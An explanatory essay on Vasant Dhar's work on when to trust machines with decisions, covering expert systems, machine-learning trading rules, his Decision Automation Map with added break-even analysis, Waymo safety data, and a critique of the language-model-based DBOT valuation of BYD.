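# Vasant Dhar on when to trust AI with decisions

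## From expert systems to trading models, 1979 to 2015

Vasant Dhar is a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business and its Center for Data Science. He has worked on artificial intelligence since 1979, and the publicity page for his book *Thinking With Machines* (2025) credits him as the first person to teach AI at Stern. In the 1990s he brought machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, to Wall Street. He later founded SCT Capital Management, a hedge fund whose programs chose its trades. In a January 2016 interview, excerpted by the data-science site Gradient Flow, he said his core question was when computers make better decisions than humans. His short answer is that people should trust a machine when it makes few mistakes and they do little damage. In 2016 he charted that answer as the Decision Automation Map, using reasoning from his earlier years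 in medicine and trading.

### Internist and the trouble with asking experts

Dhar arrived in Pittsburgh as a doctoral student with a degree in chemical engineering and no idea what AI was. Some fellow students took him to a laboratory in the medical school to ask the computer scientist Harry Pople to teach a course. Pople and the physician Jack Myers had built Internist, a program that diagnosed diseases across all of internal medicine.

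Dhar describes the visit in *Brave New World*, an episode of the long-form interview podcast The Seen and the Unseen. A white-haired doctor with a pipe was working through a case while an assistant typed for him. The program had already requested blood and urine findings. When it displayed a question about pain in the lower left abdomen, the doctor asked why that mattered. The program replied on screen that the evidence so far fitted several hypotheses, and that this question would help separate the top two.

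Internist could give that reply because it held medical knowledge as a network of causes and a hierarchy linking diseases to symptoms. It reasoned backwards from symptoms to diseases. If a disease produces a symptom, seeing the symptom makes the disease a candidate but does not prove it. Pople called this abduction, as distinct from deduction, taking the term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A program that reasons this way keeps a list of candidates, and a good next question is one whose answer will distinguish the leading ones. The reason for the question was therefore stored in the program in a form that a doctor could read.

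Dhar remembers Internist as hardly ever wrong, though this is a student's first impression recalled some forty years later. His written history of the field is less favorable. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2023) says that expert systems, programs that reason from rules and relationships stated by human specialists, often made common-sense errors and were difficult to evaluate. Getting the specialists' knowledge into them was even harder. A "knowledge engineer" had to draw each relationship out of a specialist and write it down, which could take years or even decades, and the resulting systems became brittle as they grew.

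Dhar and Pople (1987), in *Rule-Based Versus Structure-Based Models for Explaining and Generating Expert Behavior*, describe an attempt to capture how planners at a computer manufacturer decide what resources a factory needs. They began by collecting rules. A typical rule was that if more material is moving through the plant, the plant will probably (0.8) need more labour. When pressed, a planner would add that it might not if the work rules changed, someone improved the layout, or another plant took over part of the production. The 0.8 covered all these exceptions without identifying them. Planners also gave different rules at different times for what looked like the same situation. Dhar and Pople decided that the planners were often being consistent even so. The planners were building a mental model of the factory as they went, and each rule summarised that model under unstated assumptions.

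Their program, PLANET, therefore stored descriptions of the factory's parts and built a model from them. One test station might receive 110 computer modules, pass 100 to the next test and send 10 for repair. PLANET also recorded the labour, money and floor space the station needed. Doubling the volume meant recalculating the flow through every connected station. Moving module production to another site meant deleting the checking stations and their labour, which the old rule would still have predicted. PLANET coped better with change than the rules had, but people still had to describe every part and every alternative by hand.

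Dhar's other mentor was Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and one of the founders of AI. Dhar says Simon and Pople taught him how to think, by which he means asking a question with few hidden assumptions, finding out what people already know about it, and checking whether obtainable data could answer it. Simon had also shown that problems that look different can share one underlying structure. Dhar acted on this idea by applying the same methods to supermarket receipts, then to bond and stock trading, and then to professional basketball.

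### Where the knowledge comes from

In his 2023 history, Dhar divides AI into four stages. Each stage increased the supply of knowledge but also tended to make it harder for a person to see what the machine had learned.

| Stage | Source of knowledge | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Human specialists | Separate rules and relationships, in readable form |
| Machine learning | Databases as well | Depends on the method: readable rules, or the opaque weights of a neural network |
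| Deep learning | Raw images, sound and text as well | Little, because the relationships are smeared across many layers of weights |
| General intelligence | Everything, chiefly human expression on the internet | Least: nobody knows clearly what a model picks up while learning to predict text |

With machine learning, specialists no longer had to state the rules, but someone still had to describe the data in terms the machine could use. For instance, a person had to reduce an MRI scan to terms such as "inflammation" before a hospital could feed it in. Deep learning removed that step by learning the useful features from the raw image. Dhar uses "general intelligence" for large pre-trained models such as GPT-3, which people can use for many tasks without training them separately for each. His trading work belongs to the machine-learning stage, and he chose methods whose output a person could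 read.

### Patterns before reasons

In the early 1990s the market-research company Nielsen gave Dhar the purchase records of 50,000 American households and asked him to find something interesting. He used a genetic algorithm, a search method that scores a population of candidate rules, keeps the better ones, swaps parts between them, alters a few at random, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. One rule it found was that older women in the Northeast did a lot of their shopping on Thursdays. Dhar could not explain this, but Nielsen told him that Thursday was coupon day. Other patterns in the data were new to the managers.

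Later in the decade he left academia for some years and joined Morgan Stanley. He jokes that all he knew about finance was that prices go up and down. He asked a trading group for its past trades and added a description of the market at the time of each. He then searched the data with a genetic algorithm and with tree induction, which repeatedly splits data on whichever variable best separates the outcomes. The group's trades were three times as profitable when 30-day volatility, a measure of how much prices swing, was in its lowest quarter as they were at other times. The finding started an argument, because the head of the group had long been telling his researcher to look at volatility. About six months later, Dhar found the reasons for the pattern in the finance literature.

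Dhar conjectured from cases like these that patterns emerge before the reasons for them become apparent. He published the idea with his colleague Dashin Chou in 2001.

I would not lean hard on the two stories alone.

These examples are remembered successes, and they leave out the patterns for which no reason was ever found. A search through thousands of combinations will find some that fit the past by luck, and a clever person can usually think of a reason for those too. The host of The Seen and the Unseen raised this problem with Dhar, citing split-brain patients who sincerely invent explanations for what they have just done. Dhar agreed that people can fool themselves this way, but he thought the risk was smaller in fields with good theory and high predictability, both of which finance lacks.

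### Telling a pattern from an accident

Dhar needed a test that did not depend on finding the reason behind a pattern, and he settled on prediction. In *Data Science and Prediction* (2013), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who took theories seriously when they made bold predictions that could easily fail. A pattern counts as knowledge fit to act on if it holds for cases that were not used to find it, including cases from a later period.

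Dhar uses diabetes as an example. Suppose 5% of patients in a database develop complications, but the rate is many times higher among those over 36 who take six or more medications. One rule would predict complications for that group, and a simpler rule would ignore age. To choose between them, a data scientist applies both to new patients, counts the false positives (predicted complications that never occur) and false negatives (missed complications), and chooses the simpler rule if it makes fewer errors. Dhar points out that passing this test does not make a rule a guide to treatment, because people on many drugs may have been sicker to begin with, and taking the drugs away might not help them. This limitation matters less to a small trader, who wants to predict a price and cannot affect it.

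Dhar, Chou and Provost (2000), in *Discovering Interesting Patterns for Investment Decision Making with GLOWER*, had already applied this kind of test to the stock market. They assumed that nobody can predict markets most of the time, so a sensible model should mostly abstain and occasionally bet. They judged a rule of the form "if A, then B" by two numbers:

- confidence = cases with both A and B ÷ cases with A
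- support = cases with A ÷ all cases

High confidence is useless if the rule almost never applies, and a rule that applies everywhere will be wrong too often.

An algorithm that commits to the best split at each step can also miss good rules. The paper has a toy database of 20 people, half of them big spenders on roller blades. Tree induction splits on gender, the only variable that helps by itself, and arrives at men under 35, of whom five in eight (62.5%) are big spenders. It never finds the better rule, Californians under 35, of whom five in seven (71%) are big spenders. Splitting on state doesn't help by itself, because exactly half of the Californians are big spenders, the same share as in the whole database. GLOWER (Genetic Learner Overlaid With Entropy Reduction) feeds promising splits into a genetic search, which can recombine them.

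For the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the team used 11,600 records to evolve rules, 3,200 to check them during the search and another 3,200 for the final test. The task was to predict whether a stock would rise or fall over the next week. Models that tried to predict every case did about as well as guessing or holding the shares. The best version of GLOWER reached 73% confidence with 3.4% support, so it made no prediction in about 97% of cases. The 73% figure somewhat overstates how well the model would do in real trading, because the team had left out the weeks in which a stock moved little, the prices covered only two years, and trading costs would reduce any profit.

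In a second experiment, the team predicted, 20 days ahead, whether a company's earnings would be well above or well below analysts' expectations. GLOWER's rules covered about six times as many cases as tree induction's for one kind of surprise and more than twice as many for the other, with confidence at least as high. Dhar was already weighting errors by their cost. The team counted a prediction as wrong only if it confused a good surprise with a bad one, because mistaking a good surprise for a neutral result costs an investor much less.

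In *An Analysis of Genetic Algorithms for Time Series Pattern Discovery*, a talk at MIT, Dhar reported using learned patterns to run a global futures fund completely systematically, though he called this research in progress. Narrow patterns remained risky to bet on. Dhar made the case for them in *Prediction in Financial Markets* (2011), but acknowledged that several researchers had traced a disproportionate share of errors on new data to such patterns.

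### Trusting a model that is wrong almost half the time

A trading model can be worth investing in even if it is wrong nearly half the time. To illustrate with arithmetic that is not Dhar's, suppose a program places *n* independent bets a day, each with a 51% chance of winning one dollar and a 49% chance of losing one. Each bet earns two cents on average, so the expected daily profit is 0.02*n* dollars. The standard deviation is only about √*n* dollars, so as the number of bets increases, the expected profit grows faster than the typical swing around it.

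With one bet a day, the program loses money on 49% of days. With 7,000 bets a day, its daily profit averages $140, with a standard deviation of about $84. It then loses money only when the result is more than about 1.67 standard deviations below average. This happens on a little under 5% of days, or roughly one day in a month of 21 trading days.

Even a slight correlation between bets greatly weakens this protection. If every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small sample, the expected profit is still $140, but the standard deviation rises to about $705, and the program loses on about 42% of days, or nine trading days a month. The 7,000 bets then give no more protection than 99 independent ones, and adding more bets can't raise that number above 100. A charge of two cents per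 bet would also eliminate the expected profit.

Real bets move together because one piece of news can affect many positions at once. When the NYU Center for Data Science asked Dhar about the biggest weakness of machines in finance, he named noise, random shocks and unpredictable events, and added that humans have trouble with them too.

In his 2015 article "Should You Trust Your Money to a Robot?", Dhar argued that the answer depends on how long the investor holds an investment, according to NYU Stern's summary. Machines had already taken over high-frequency trading, where positions last from minutes to a day, because it involves many decisions and provides plenty of data to learn from. For investments held for months or years, he thought the best human investors, such as Warren Buffett, were far more insightful than machines. Investors make few such long-term decisions, so a small edge has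 little chance to add up. But most people also invest badly over long periods, so Buffett's success is a poor argument for trusting the average fund manager. Dhar worked mainly on positions held for days or weeks.

After two decades of running trading programs, Dhar wrote in *Machine Learning Won't Crack the Stock Market* that the market had no code to crack and that trading was a constant search for an edge.

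### What counts as an explanation

Dhar and his colleagues observed that financial decision makers tend to distrust models they cannot thoroughly understand. The researchers usually limited GLOWER's rules to four or five variables so that experts could read and criticise them, and called the result a "loose theory" of the problem.

Dhar accepts an explanation of a model that covers when it works, when it fails, and which familiar strategy it resembles, without requiring a full causal account or a reading of every weight in a network. The volatility finding met much of that standard months before he knew the reason for it, because the traders could see in which markets they made money and in which they did not. If a model mostly buys what has been rising, an investor can recognise the familiar strategy of trend following and will know to expect losses when prices turn.

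## The 2016 framework: how often a machine errs and what an error costs

Knowing how a model behaves doesn't settle whether it should make the decision. In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in May 2016, Dhar proposed a general way to choose between a person and a machine. He based the article on some 25 years of building prediction systems with collaborators in finance, healthcare, education and sports, and meant it for managers, investors, regulators and policy makers.

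### From a coin toss to a driverless car

Dhar first placed problems on a line by their predictability, meaning how much better than random we should expect the best current systems to perform. A coin toss is at the left end, because no system can beat chance on it. Long-term investing is next, since people typically do no better than random. Short-term trading is slightly more predictable, and high-frequency trading is more predictable again, where a small edge repeated thousands of times can be enough to make a profit. Credit-card fraud detection and spam filtering are further right, although both still produced many false positives and false negatives in 2016.

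Dhar put highly structured problems at the right end, with driverless cars as his example. Engineers understand the physics of driving well. Other vehicles add some uncertainty, but he thought machines could learn to drive much more safely than people do on average.

Dhar thought it a mistake to divide problems between machines and people by predictability alone, because the consequences of an error matter at least as much as how often errors happen.

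### The Decision Automation Map

He therefore added a vertical axis for cost per error, in money or some other measure of harm, and called the chart the Decision Automation Map, or DA-MAP. The NYU Center for Data Science summarised the two axes as how often things go wrong and how bad it is when they do.

Spam filters and driverless cars are both fairly predictable, but they are far apart on the new axis because their errors differ in how much harm they can do. Engineers tune a spam filter so that it rarely blocks legitimate mail, and the spam that gets through does little harm. A driverless car's mistake can do serious harm, as can a military drone's if it bombs a hospital instead of a munitions depot. Dhar saw two differences between drones and cars: people tolerate more errors in war than on suburban roads, and a drone spares a pilot the danger of flying over enemy territory. The map has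 no axis for the second difference, which is a benefit of automation.

The automation frontier is an upward-sloping line that separates problems fit for machines (below) from those that people should keep (above). The more serious the consequences of an error, the more predictable a problem must be before a machine should take it over. High-frequency trading and online advertising were below the line, and firms had already automated much of both. Diabetes prediction was above it because the best systems of the time missed too many cases, which can lead to the loss of a limb, and raised too many false alarms, which can lead to needless tests or drugs.

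Dhar drew two possible frontiers, one straight and one convex. The convex one stays low over most of the chart and climbs steeply towards the right, so it leaves less of the chart to machines. He called it more stringent but gave no method for choosing between them.

A problem's position on the map can also change. Better data and algorithms move problems to the right, and Dhar expected genomic and other personal data to move diabetes prediction a long way, perhaps far enough for trustworthy robotic healthcare professionals. (He returned to AI doctors in 2026.) New regulation moves a problem up by raising the cost of an error, while lighter regulation or reduced liability moves it down. Changes in social norms can also move a problem, as would happen with drones if the public turned against drone warfare.

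Dhar kept the two questions in later versions of the framework. In his 2018 TEDx talk, *When Should We Trust Machines?*, he applied them to investing, sports, driverless cars and social media under the name "trust matrix". The chart became a "trust heatmap" in his 2025 book, and a newsletter piece, Acronym's *BTS*, reproduced the heatmap with the automation frontier still on it.

### A break-even formula

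Dhar gave no formula for the frontier. The one below is not his. It compares the expected cost of having a person or a machine make the same decision, assuming that the machine costs almost nothing to run. The person's cost is the human error rate times the cost per error, plus the value of the person's time. The machine's cost is its own error rate times the cost per error. The machine is therefore the cheaper choice when:

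machine error rate < human error rate + (cost of the human's time ÷ cost per error)

Suppose the person errs 4% of the time and spends $5 worth of time on each decision.

| Cost per error | Expected cost of a human decision | Highest tolerable machine error rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5.40 | 54% |
| $100 | $9 | 9% |
| $1,000 | $45 | 4.5% |
| $100,000 | $4,005 | 4.005% |

At $10 per error, flipping a coin on a yes-or-no question would be cheaper than asking the person, since being wrong half the time costs only $5 on average. At $1,000, the time saved hardly matters, and the machine has to be nearly as accurate as the person. These limits form an upward-sloping, convex frontier when plotted on Dhar's axes, with accuracy standing in for predictability. The frontier rises almost vertically as the machine's error rate approaches 4%. Under these assumptions, the stricter of his two frontiers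 is better supported.

The formula and the map conflict when errors are costly. Under the formula, a machine that errs less often than the person passes at any cost per error, because a higher cost also applies to the person's more frequent errors. On Dhar's map, a high enough cost per error can leave the decision with the person, even if the person errs more often.

The map is defensible here only if something counts against the machine besides the average harm it does, such as the chance of a rare disaster, extra legal liability, or an aversion to being hurt by a machine. Suppose a loss caused by a machine counts *k* times as much as the same loss caused by a person. When stakes are high, the machine must err less than 1/*k* as often as the person. With *k* = 10, the limit in the example falls from about 4% to about 0.4%. The choice of *k* is partly a moral judgment, so two people could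 agree on every error rate and still disagree about it.

### What the two axes leave out

The formula requires the human error rate, which Dhar's map leaves out. He measures predictability by comparing a machine with chance rather than with the person it would replace. He put diabetes prediction above the frontier because the systems made too many mistakes, but he gave no figure for how many mistakes doctors make. If people do no better than chance at long-term investing, low predictability is no reason to leave it to them. Dhar does compare people with machines in the text, as when he expects machines to drive more safely. One could keep the idea by drawing a separate frontier for each problem, based on how well people handle it, but then no single line would divide the chart.

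A single cost figure also merges false positives with false negatives. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, a missed case costs $10,000 and a false alarm costs $200. Program A misses 20 cases and raises 30 false alarms, so its 50 errors cost $206,000. Program B misses 5 cases and raises 95 false alarms. It makes twice as many errors, but they cost $69,000, about a third as much. The average cost per error is $4,120 for A and $690 for B, so the height of "diabetes prediction" on the map depends on how someone tunes the program. Dhar knew that the two kinds of error can differ in cost, since his spam and diabetes examples both rely on this and his stock-market research had weighted errors by their cost. Someone using the map would need to work out the two costs separately before plotting anything.

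Many machines can also make the same error at once. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the robotaxi company Waymo estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the same defect. On faster roads, a car that detected possibly impassable flood water might slow down but not stop. Waymo decided on the recall after an empty car drove into a flooded stretch of one such road on April 20, 2026. One storm could lead many identical cars to make this error in the same hour, whereas human drivers don't all misjudge floods in the same way. An average error rate doesn't show this risk, just as average profit per trade doesn't show the risk of correlated bets.

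The 2016 article does not discuss shared faults. Dhar could best reply that cost per error can be in any unit of harm, so an analyst can enter a fleet-wide failure as one error with a very high cost. Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo restricted where and when all the affected cars could drive on the day of the incident. But a fix can also fall short across a whole fleet. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo updated its cars in November 2025 so that they would stay stopped for school buses instead of moving to get out of other vehicles' way. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

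Dhar called edge cases, which are situations new to a machine, perhaps the biggest challenge for machines that learn from data. His example was a minor accident that Google's driverless car had when it encountered obstacles in the road. People can apply common sense to unfamiliar situations, but nobody can be sure what a machine has learned that would apply.

This makes the error rate uncertain. If a machine has handled 1,000 independent cases without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 0.3%, since the upper 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases. At that rate, the expected cost per decision is 30 cents if an error costs $100, and $3,000 if it costs $1 million. The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, which edge cases do not.

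Dhar answered that the more uncertainty there is about edge cases, the more we will prefer human intuition and common sense. That is sensible, but it makes uncertainty a third quantity, which the map does not show. Relying on human judgment also requires a person who can step in. In *Machines Make Mistakes*, a 2019 *Newsweek* article about the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, Dhar asked how people can regain control when an automated system goes wrong. Early evidence from the crashes pointed to an anti-stall feature that even experienced pilots did not know well enough.

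If a company bears only a tenth of each $1,000 loss, it faces a cost of $100 per error and will accept a machine that errs 9% of the time, even though the break-even rate for everyone together is 4.5%. In Dhar's framework, regulation and liability can correct this by raising the company's cost to match the harm. Yet he also suggested that laws limiting the liability of driverless cars could help insurance markets emerge, which would lower the cost of an error. Such laws would reduce what the company pays without reducing the harm to people injured in crashes. The insurance part of his forecast is starting to happen, as Waymo has partnered with Allianz Partners on insurance and claims for its planned services in London and Munich.

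### Do people trust machines in this way?

Dhar was writing about when people should trust machines, which often differs from when they do. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the habit of preferring human judgment to an algorithm even after seeing evidence that the algorithm does better. Berkeley Dietvorst of the University of Chicago, who has studied it at length, discusses it in MIT Sloan Management Review's *When People Don’t Trust Algorithms*. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Under what circumstances do we find robots trustworthy*, people compared human and algorithmic judgments of business-school applicants, and the algorithms consistently did better. PBS's *Robots are the future and we don’t trust them* describes students who could accept flaws in other people but not in the machine.

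In 2020, Soaham Bharti and Dietvorst offered an explanation based on nine studies, which the Association for Psychological Science summarises in *A Cloudy Future*. People feel a large difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, but only a small difference between a bad forecast and a somewhat worse one. So they choose the method that seems most likely to be almost exactly right, even if it is worse on average.

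In a hypothetical example, an algorithm is always off by 10 points, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 24 points the other half. The algorithm is better on average, since the human's average error is 12 points. But if people feel an error as the square root of its size, the algorithm's errors feel like 3.2 each time and the human's feel like 2.4 on average, so the human seems better.

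The less predictable the problem, the less likely an algorithm is to be almost exactly right, and the more people turn to human judgment. Dhar's map also counts low predictability against the machine. But Bharti and Dietvorst's participants chose human judgment in cases where the algorithm was the better forecaster, and Dhar's map does not correct that mistake because it leaves out the human error rate. Their explanation also does not involve the cost of an error, so it does not support Dhar's vertical axis as a description of how people behave.

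Better technology may not end the aversion, since Bharti and Dietvorst think people may refuse even the best possible algorithm when the outcome is inherently uncertain. More recently, Noema's essay on driverless cars, *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argued that strong safety data had not increased public trust. This is an observer's judgment and not an experiment, but it is consistent with the aversion.

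### Driverless cars after ten years

In 2016 Dhar expected driverless cars to become safer than human drivers on average. There is now enough data to check this for one company, Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

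| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it bases them on crash reports that the regulator requires, uses methods from peer-reviewed papers and publishes the data for others to check. It raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, which favours Waymo in the comparison. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

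The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's cars can also get remote help from a person in unusual situations, so the figures describe a machine with human backup. The map has no position for this arrangement, although it is one practical way to handle edge cases.

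The data are thinnest for the worst errors. The 95% figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths alone. Noema counts two deaths and one serious injury in crashes involving driverless Waymos, and says the Waymo was not at fault in any of them. In one, a driver going about 98 mph in San Francisco set off a seven-car crash that hit an empty Waymo. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports a later death in Dallas in August 2026, after another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into a Waymo's path.

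An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, looked only at crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

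The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company, because American rules require firms to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Dhar's map shows driverless cars as a single point, but the evidence for moving that point comes only from Waymo's cars on city streets.

Those cars crash less often than people, so they pass under the break-even formula however harmful a crash is, unless harm caused by a machine counts for more. Human drivers had 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile in Waymo's data, and 3.2 times as many police-reportable crashes in the institute's. To prefer the human driver, someone would have to consider a crash involving a machine more than three to six times as bad as the same crash involving a human driver, depending on which figure they used.

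Semafor argued that a single death for which Waymo was responsible could shut the company down, but it also cited a 2017 report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, on how waiting for perfect driverless cars would harm people. In a passage of his 2025 book quoted by Acronym, Dhar suggested that driverless cars might have reached a turning point that year as they became more aware of their surroundings. In August 2026 he was still using them as his example of a high cost per error. He is right that one crash can kill, but so can a human driver's crash, and driverless cars have the better safety record so far.

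## Language models and the Damodaran bot, 2022 to 2026

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It does thousands of jobs, so nobody can give it a single error rate the way Waymo can count crashes per mile for cars that do one job. This became a practical problem for Dhar after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He had thought machines could not handle long-term investing, which is near the coin-toss end of his map. Language models led him to try it with a system that values companies the way his NYU colleague Aswath Damodaran does.

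### Why an error rate is hard to state

In his 2023 history, Dhar noted that ChatGPT could explain why a joke was funny or summarise a legal document, but it misread "the trophy wouldn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small", taking "it" to mean the trophy. Newer models handle such sentences easily, but the example shows why reliability is hard to estimate, because success at one task doesn't reliably predict success at another, even one that people find easier. A doctor could look for gaps in Internist's knowledge in advance by reading its links between diseases and symptoms, but nobody can do this with a language model because its knowledge is spread across billions of weights.

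Wrong answers are also hard to spot. The model learns to produce likely text, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. People usually call a credible-looking false answer a hallucination. An invented profit margin, for example, looks like a real one until someone checks the accounts. The investment writer Joachim Klement warns that these errors can go unnoticed when one model passes its work to another and no person checks each step (Klement (2026), in *Flippin’ heck*). If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only 82% of the time.

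Dhar's own example of inconsistency is a small trial that he and Sedoc ran in early November 2024 and describe in *DBOT* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2025). They asked ChatGPT for a yes or no on buying each of five investments to hold for a year: the S&P 500, Microsoft, Google, the Chinese carmaker BYD and the chipmaker Nvidia. It answered yes to all but Nvidia. Minutes later they asked again without requiring a yes or no, and it listed pros and cons but made no decision. When they pressed it to decide, it reversed its advice on both Nvidia and BYD. When they made it weigh the pros and cons before deciding, it gave a different answer again.

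ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, so a handful of questions to one 2024 model can't separate the effect of the wording from chance. A larger test that Klement describes measured the effect of chance alone. Researchers from several countries and investment firms gave management's discussion of results from the 100 largest US companies to Gemini 3.1 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, and asked it to recommend buying, holding or selling each stock. Running the model again on the same text changed the recommendation in about 11% of cases, or about 9% when the text was an earnings call transcript.

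Klement attributes these reversals to hallucination, but a model can change its recommendation without stating anything false. If each question has one right answer, at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong, so 11% disagreement implies an average error rate of at least 5.5%. The disagreement rate sets no upper limit on the error rate, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

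### Imitating Damodaran

Damodaran is a finance professor who has published thousands of company valuations, along with the spreadsheets and reasoning behind them. Dhar recalled in an interview with The Motley Fool (2026) that he first asked Damodaran in 2015 about building a bot, and they agreed that it would be too hard. Long-term investors make too few decisions to train a machine on the results. Language models made the idea more feasible because they could learn from Damodaran's writing as well as from market data.

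Dhar and João Sedoc, an NYU colleague who works on language models, first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on Damodaran's blog, meaning they trained the existing model further on his posts. The resulting model imitated Damodaran's writing style, but its reasoning was that of a generic analyst. It produced valuations from what it had learned in training instead of calculating them with a valuation model.

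They also tried the "deep research" modes of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's o3-mini, which plan an investigation, search the web, reason over what they find and write a report. These reports were better, but other people's valuations dominated the framing, so the reports combined opinions already on the internet. The analysis of cash flows was also superficial, and adding financial data to the planning stage did little to deepen it.

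Dhar and Sedoc therefore did the calculation in Damodaran's spreadsheet, which he calls the Ginzu, and used language models to choose its inputs and explain its results.

### How DBOT works

The Damodaran bot, or DBOT, estimates the cash a company will generate for its investors and converts it into a value today. Four "value drivers" do most of the work: sales growth, operating margin (profit from operations as a share of sales), the cost of capital, and the ratio of sales to capital. In simplified form:

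- free cash flow = sales × operating margin × (1 − tax rate) − reinvestment
- reinvestment = increase in sales ÷ sales-to-capital ratio

To grow sales by 68 billion at a ratio of 1.2, the company has to invest about 57 billion. The spreadsheet discounts future cash at the cost of capital, which is the return investors require. At 8.89% a year, 100 received in ten years is worth about 43 today.

Several agents, each a language model with a limited task, work on the valuation.

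| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | Calls the other agents and assembles the valuation |
| Valuation | Takes company accounts from databases, sets the drivers and runs the spreadsheet |
| Sensitivity | Changes the drivers and records how the value responds |
| Consensus | Collects other analysts' estimates |
| Comparables | Collects figures for similar companies |
| News | Reads headlines, then opening paragraphs, then full articles, keeping what affects value |
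| Plotting | Draws the charts |
| Report writer | Drafts the text, which a "critic" checks for data, sources and length |

The report writer can read the spreadsheet but not change it, so it can't adjust the numbers to fit its story. Dividing the work also lets Dhar and Sedoc test each part separately and replace that part's language model when a better one appears.

DBOT always begins by making an initial valuation, testing other assumptions, and then bringing in analysts' estimates, comparable companies and the news. A language model then chooses which agent to call next, based on what the agents have found and how far DBOT's estimate is from the market price. This repeats until the estimate settles, and then the report writer takes over. The whole process takes a few minutes per company.

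Dhar and Sedoc call this freedom to choose the next step one of the "gifts and risks" of general-purpose models. The loop also weakens DBOT's independence from the market, because the sensitivity agent can look for assumptions that would bring the valuation closer to the market price. An estimate has settled when further steps no longer change it much, but it may still be wrong.

### The BYD valuation

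On November 4, 2024, DBOT valued BYD at $420 a share when the market price was $253.60, which amounted to a recommendation to buy. It forecast sales growth of 10% in the next year and 7% for several years after that, slowing to about 4.4%. It also forecast that the operating margin would dip to 5% in the next year and eventually reach 7%.

| Step | Amount as printed, in billions |
|---|---|
| Cash flows over the next ten years, discounted | $41.1 |
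| Value of everything after year ten, discounted | $346.0 |
| Value of the operating business | $387.1 |
| Minus debt | $46.9 |
| Plus cash and other holdings, net | $121.6 |
| Value of the shareholders' stake | $461.8 |
| Divided by 1.098 billion shares | $420.60 a share |

About 89% of the operating business's value comes from after year ten, when the forecast is least certain. Yet the share values in DBOT's table of alternative scenarios range only from $417 to $468, because the table changes only the next year's growth and margin. Extending its 10% growth row down to a 5% margin, DBOT's own forecast for the next year, confirms this by giving exactly DBOT's share value of $420.60. The table's lowest margin is 6%, so every scenario in it assumes a higher margin for the next year than DBOT forecast. Lowering the margin after year ten from 7% to 6% would by itself take about $45 off the share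 value, leaving about $376.

The dollar signs in DBOT's valuation table are almost certainly wrong too. The table starts from revenue of $682.3 billion, which would have given BYD about as much revenue as Walmart, while DBOT's text gives BYD's 2023 revenue as 662.6 billion yuan.

The share count looks like a more serious mistake. BYD had about 2.9 billion shares at the time, of which 1.098 billion traded in Hong Kong and the rest in Shenzhen. DBOT appears to have divided the whole company's value by the Hong Kong shares alone. Dividing by all the shares gives about 159 per share, which is well below the market price and changes the recommendation from buy to sell.

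Dhar and Sedoc wrote that they had found no errors in this report, though they advised readers to examine machine-written analysis very carefully. They noted that BYD's shares had risen considerably since the recommendation. But a rise in one company's share price is weak evidence that the method works, especially if the valuation depended on a wrong share count.

### Framing questions

Damodaran reviewed the BYD report and called it "for the most part, well done", though he thought it could have been half as long. His comments in the paper do not mention the share count, so the inputs still need to be checked even after a favourable review by the expert DBOT imitates.

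When Dhar and Sedoc pressed him on what was missing, he gave three questions that would have shaped his own analysis. He asked whether the move to electric cars would be as smooth as predicted, since he expected slower adoption and a comeback for hybrids. He also asked what part the Chinese government would play and whether the market would split, with BYD selling to the mass market and Tesla to richer buyers.

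Dhar and Sedoc call these framing questions because the answers determine what the rest of the analysis examines. Slower adoption would reduce BYD's sales growth, and being limited to cheap cars would reduce its long-run margin, which DBOT's scenario table did not change. An earlier DBOT report mentioned the Chinese government but did not include an analysis of how Beijing might help or hinder BYD abroad.

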